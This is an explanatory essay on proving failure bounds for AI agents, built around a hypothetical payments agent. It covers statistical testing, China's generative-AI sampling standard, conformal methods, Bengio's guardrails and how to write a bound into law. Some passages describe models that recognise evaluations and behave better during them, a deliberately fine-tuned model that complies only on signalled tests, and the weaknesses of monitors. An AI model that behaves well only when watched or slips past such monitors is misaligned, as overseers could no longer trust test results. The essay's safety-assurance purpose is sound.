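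*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the general industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at the most demanding safety level, while recognising that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability. These positions are compatible because a test that supports a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 is useful even if the target is 1 in a billion, as long as nobody reports it as evidence that the software meets the target.

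Littlewood and Strigini also suggest setting a less strict requirement when a system first enters service, and openly presenting it as a political decision about acceptable risk. A regulator could limit the payments agent to 1,000 invoices a day for its first months. At the bound of 1 in 10,000, that allows about one forbidden payment every ten days, and each month without one adds another 30,000 trials under real conditions. The right starting level also depends on what the system replaces. In 1993 they pointed out that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, because human surgeons often make mistakes.

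### China's sampling standard

Nobody can examine every answer a chatbot might give, so China uses sampling to check compliance with its absolute ban on illegal AI content. The current technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets the pass rates. It was issued on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025, according to *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), the official text from China's market regulator, SAMR.

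Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated the standard as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). It lists 31 kinds of risk, which range from incitement to subvert state power to age discrimination and infringement of privacy. The main tests are:

| What assessors sample | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model output, checked by people | 1,000 test questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
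| Model output, checked by keywords or classifiers | 1,000 test questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

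The 90% rate is one of the standard's main requirements, while the sample sizes come from an annex of reference methods. The bank of questions about risky content must contain at least 2,000 questions and be updated at least once a month. Providers must also reassess a model after important updates.

A model that refused everything would pass the first refusal test but fail the second, so a provider can't meet the standard with a filter that blocks all prompts.

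The pass mark has no margin for chance. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89% will score at least 90% on 1,000 questions about one time in six. To support a true rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, the model would need about 916 acceptable answers instead of 900. Even a perfect score on 1,000 questions would support only a failure rate below 0.3%.

The 90% pass mark applies to questions that concentrate on risky subjects, and to the model's raw output before any filter in the finished service. It therefore doesn't mean that one in ten answers to ordinary users may be illegal. But a pass also sets no limit on how often ordinary users receive illegal content, because the questions aren't a random sample of what users ask.

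The standard's test helps officials decide which services may operate, and the prohibition still applies to each illegal answer afterwards. The two are consistent, although a provider may find the combination uncomfortable. CSET questions how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given the fierce competition and rapid releases in China's AI industry.

### When conditions change

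A system's failure rate depends on the environment it runs in. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. Suppose the payments agent makes a forbidden payment on 1 in 1,000 foreign invoices and 1 in a million domestic ones. While 1% of invoices are foreign, it fails about once in 91,000 invoices and easily meets the bound of 1 in 10,000. If the firm expands abroad and the foreign share rises to 30%, the agent fails about once in 3,300 invoices and no longer meets the bound, even though its code is unchanged.

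Fraudsters change the conditions on purpose. If only one wording in a million makes the agent pay without approval, random tests will probably miss it. But a fraudster who finds that wording can use it on every invoice they send, and the failure rate for those invoices will be 100%. A failure bound based on ordinary invoices therefore gives little protection against attack. A regulator can hire people to attack the system and count how often they succeed, but the result depends on how skilled they are and how long they try.

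The trials must also be independent. If 30,000 test invoices come from 300 suppliers, and each supplier uses the same layout every time, the test may provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, which would support a bound of only 1 in 100.

Failures can also coincide when a provider uses two safeguards. Suppose two classifiers each miss 1 forged invoice in 1,000. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same forgery only once in a million. But suppose 1% of forgeries are very good, each classifier independently misses a tenth of those, and neither misses any others. Each still misses 1 in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same forgery once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if all their mistakes were independent. Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments with separately written programs found this kind of effect. The danger is probably greater when both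 safeguards use the same language model.

### Systems that behave differently in tests

A clean record is also worthless if the agent behaves well only during tests, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In 2025 and 2026 researchers and AI companies found that leading models can often tell an evaluation from ordinary use. Some models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, and in some experiments they behaved better after doing so.

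Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalizes the problem in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. Suppose two agents follow different norms but behave identically in every situation a test covers. For example, one might always obey the payment rule, while the other might obey it only when it detects a test. The test produces the same results with the same probabilities for both, so no analysis of those results can show which agent is being tested, even after more trials of the same kind.

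The proof is short because the theorem assumes that two such agents exist. Santos-Grueiro accepts that the result follows directly from the fact that tests are finite, and does not present it as a universal impossibility result. To show that such agents can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation. The model complied perfectly on those prompts but behaved differently when the prompt only hinted at an evaluation. The fine-tuning took no special techniques, but the experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour arises by accident.

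Unlike the limit set by Rice's theorem, this one arises because the tester sees only the system's behaviour. Examining the system's internals might therefore help, but unlimited computing power would not.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a more practical result. If an agent is equally likely to be in a test or in use, the probability of any given action can differ between the two by at most √(2I), where I is the amount of information the agent's surroundings give it about which one it is in. An agent that can't tell the difference at all has to behave the same in both.

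The formula guarantees that the two probabilities differ by no more than 1 in 10,000 only if I is at most about seven billionths of a bit, where one bit would tell the agent exactly which situation it is in. A single made-up company name could reveal more than that. The formula gives only the worst case, and an agent that recognises a test may still behave as usual. But a tester who relies on realism alone to exclude the worst case can make almost no mistakes.

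For a payments agent, the best solution is to collect the evidence while the agent is in use. If a monitor blocks forbidden payments, the provider can let the agent handle real invoices and count each blocked request as a failure, although no money leaves the account. At a million invoices a day, 30,000 trials take about 43 minutes. Testing this way removes the difference between test and use, as long as the monitor covers every way the agent can pay. It doesn't rule out an agent that waits for a particular date before it attempts a forbidden payment, and it doesn't count failures that the monitor can't recognise.

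### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, can attach a failure bound to a classifier without assuming that the classifier is any good. Suppose a classifier gives each invoice a suspicion score, and the firm wants to catch at least 99% of forgeries. It proceeds as follows:

1. The firm collects 999 known forgeries that the classifier has not seen in training, and scores them.
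2. It finds the tenth-lowest score and makes this the threshold.
3. The agent holds back every new invoice that scores at or above the threshold.

If every ordering of the new forgery and the 999 forgeries was equally likely, then, ignoring ties, the new forgery's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from lowest to highest among the 1,000. It falls below the threshold only if it is among the lowest ten, which has a probability of 10 in 1,000, or 1%. A poor classifier gets the same guarantee, but its threshold may be so low that the agent also holds back nearly every genuine invoice.

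The guarantee is an average over forgeries and over the collection of examples, so the agent could miss every forgery of some rare type and still miss only 1% overall. Fraudsters who learn which forgeries get through will send more of them, and the new forgeries will then no longer resemble the old. The method also needs many examples to guarantee a low miss rate. With 999 examples, the lowest rate it can guarantee without holding back everything is 1 in 1,000, and one in a billion would take about a billion examples. Conformal methods are useful for setting thresholds in stable conditions, but like ordinary testing, they assume that future cases will resemble past ones.

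### Bengio's probabilistic guardrails

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from each action an AI agent is about to take, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a set limit. Bengio wants the estimates to come from a separate AI system that has no goals of its own and is designed only to explain the available evidence.

Usually several theories fit the evidence, and they may imply different risks for the same action. Suppose a supplier asks the payments agent to send money to a new account. One theory, with a 90% probability given the evidence, is that the supplier has changed banks, in which case the risk of fraud is 0.1%. The other is that someone has broken into the supplier's email, in which case the risk is 30%. The weighted average risk is about 3.1%, so a guardrail with a limit of 5% would let the payment through.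 A cautious guardrail uses the worst theory that is still reasonably plausible, gets 30%, and blocks the payment.

Bengio and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, the true probability of harm is very likely to be no higher than such a cautious estimate. The result applies to a single action in its specific circumstances, whereas ordinary tests and conformal methods give averages over many cases. This could help in new situations, where there are no past cases to count.

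These conditions are hard to meet. The set of theories the guardrail includes must contain the true one, or one close to it, and that theory's initial probability must not be too low. If nobody has thought of stolen email accounts, the guardrail will underestimate the risk however carefully it weighs the other theories. The guardrail must also calculate the probabilities accurately. Exact calculation is infeasible for realistic sets of theories, so a neural network would have to approximate them, and its errors would need their own failure bound. Finally, somebody has to define harm, which is as difficult here as it is in a mathematical proof.

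### Writing a failure bound into law

A law that only requires an AI system to be "99.99% safe" leaves out almost everything that gives the number a meaning. For the payments agent, a usable version might read:

*The provider must show with 95% confidence that the agent requests an unapproved payment on fewer than 1 in 10,000 invoices above 10,000 euros. The test must use invoices drawn at random from those the firm received in the previous three months. The provider must repeat the test after every change to the model, its instructions or its tools, and at least once a year.*

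The event here is a request, so a request the monitor blocks still counts. If the drafters had written "makes an unapproved payment", a provider with a good monitor could pass even if its agent constantly tried to break the rule.

The unit of exposure can change the result a hundredfold. If only 1% of invoices are above 10,000 euros, a random sample of 30,000 contains about 300 that can test the rule. If the sample shows no failures, it supports a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for all invoices, but only below 1 in 100 for the large ones. Aviation faces a similar choice, and Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour because the risk is highest at take-off and landing. The FAA averages the probability per flight hour over the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type, so the risk in one phase of a flight can be much higher than the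 average. A rate also doesn't limit the total number of failures, so a law might set a stricter bound for agents that handle more invoices.

The distribution specifies which cases the bound covers and how often each kind occurs. Sampling cases from the firm's recent invoices makes the test realistic for that firm, but the result doesn't apply to another firm with different suppliers. The provider of an agent with thousands of customers could test it separately for several types of firm. If legislators also want protection against fraud, they should require separate tests with attackers and not average the two results.

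As Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out, nobody can be certain that a claimed failure bound is true, and more evidence rarely removes the doubt completely. Suppose a regulator is 95% sure that an agent fails on fewer than one in 10,000 invoices. The remaining doubt is that the test may have been unrealistic, in which case the regulator has no idea how the agent behaves. In the worst case it would fail every time, so the probability of failure on the next invoice could be as high as about 5%. Making the bound ten times stricter would hardly change this figure, but checking that the test was realistic could change it a great deal. The law should therefore require the provider to justify the assumptions behind the bound as well as the calculation.

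Retesting is necessary because a new model, a new tool or a new mix of invoices can make the old result irrelevant. The law could also require monitoring of live records to detect a change between tests. If the agent handles a million invoices a day that are each above 10,000 euros, the bound allows an average of about 100 forbidden requests a day. A day with 150 would be extremely unlikely if the bound still held and the failures were independent, so the law could require an immediate retest if that happened.
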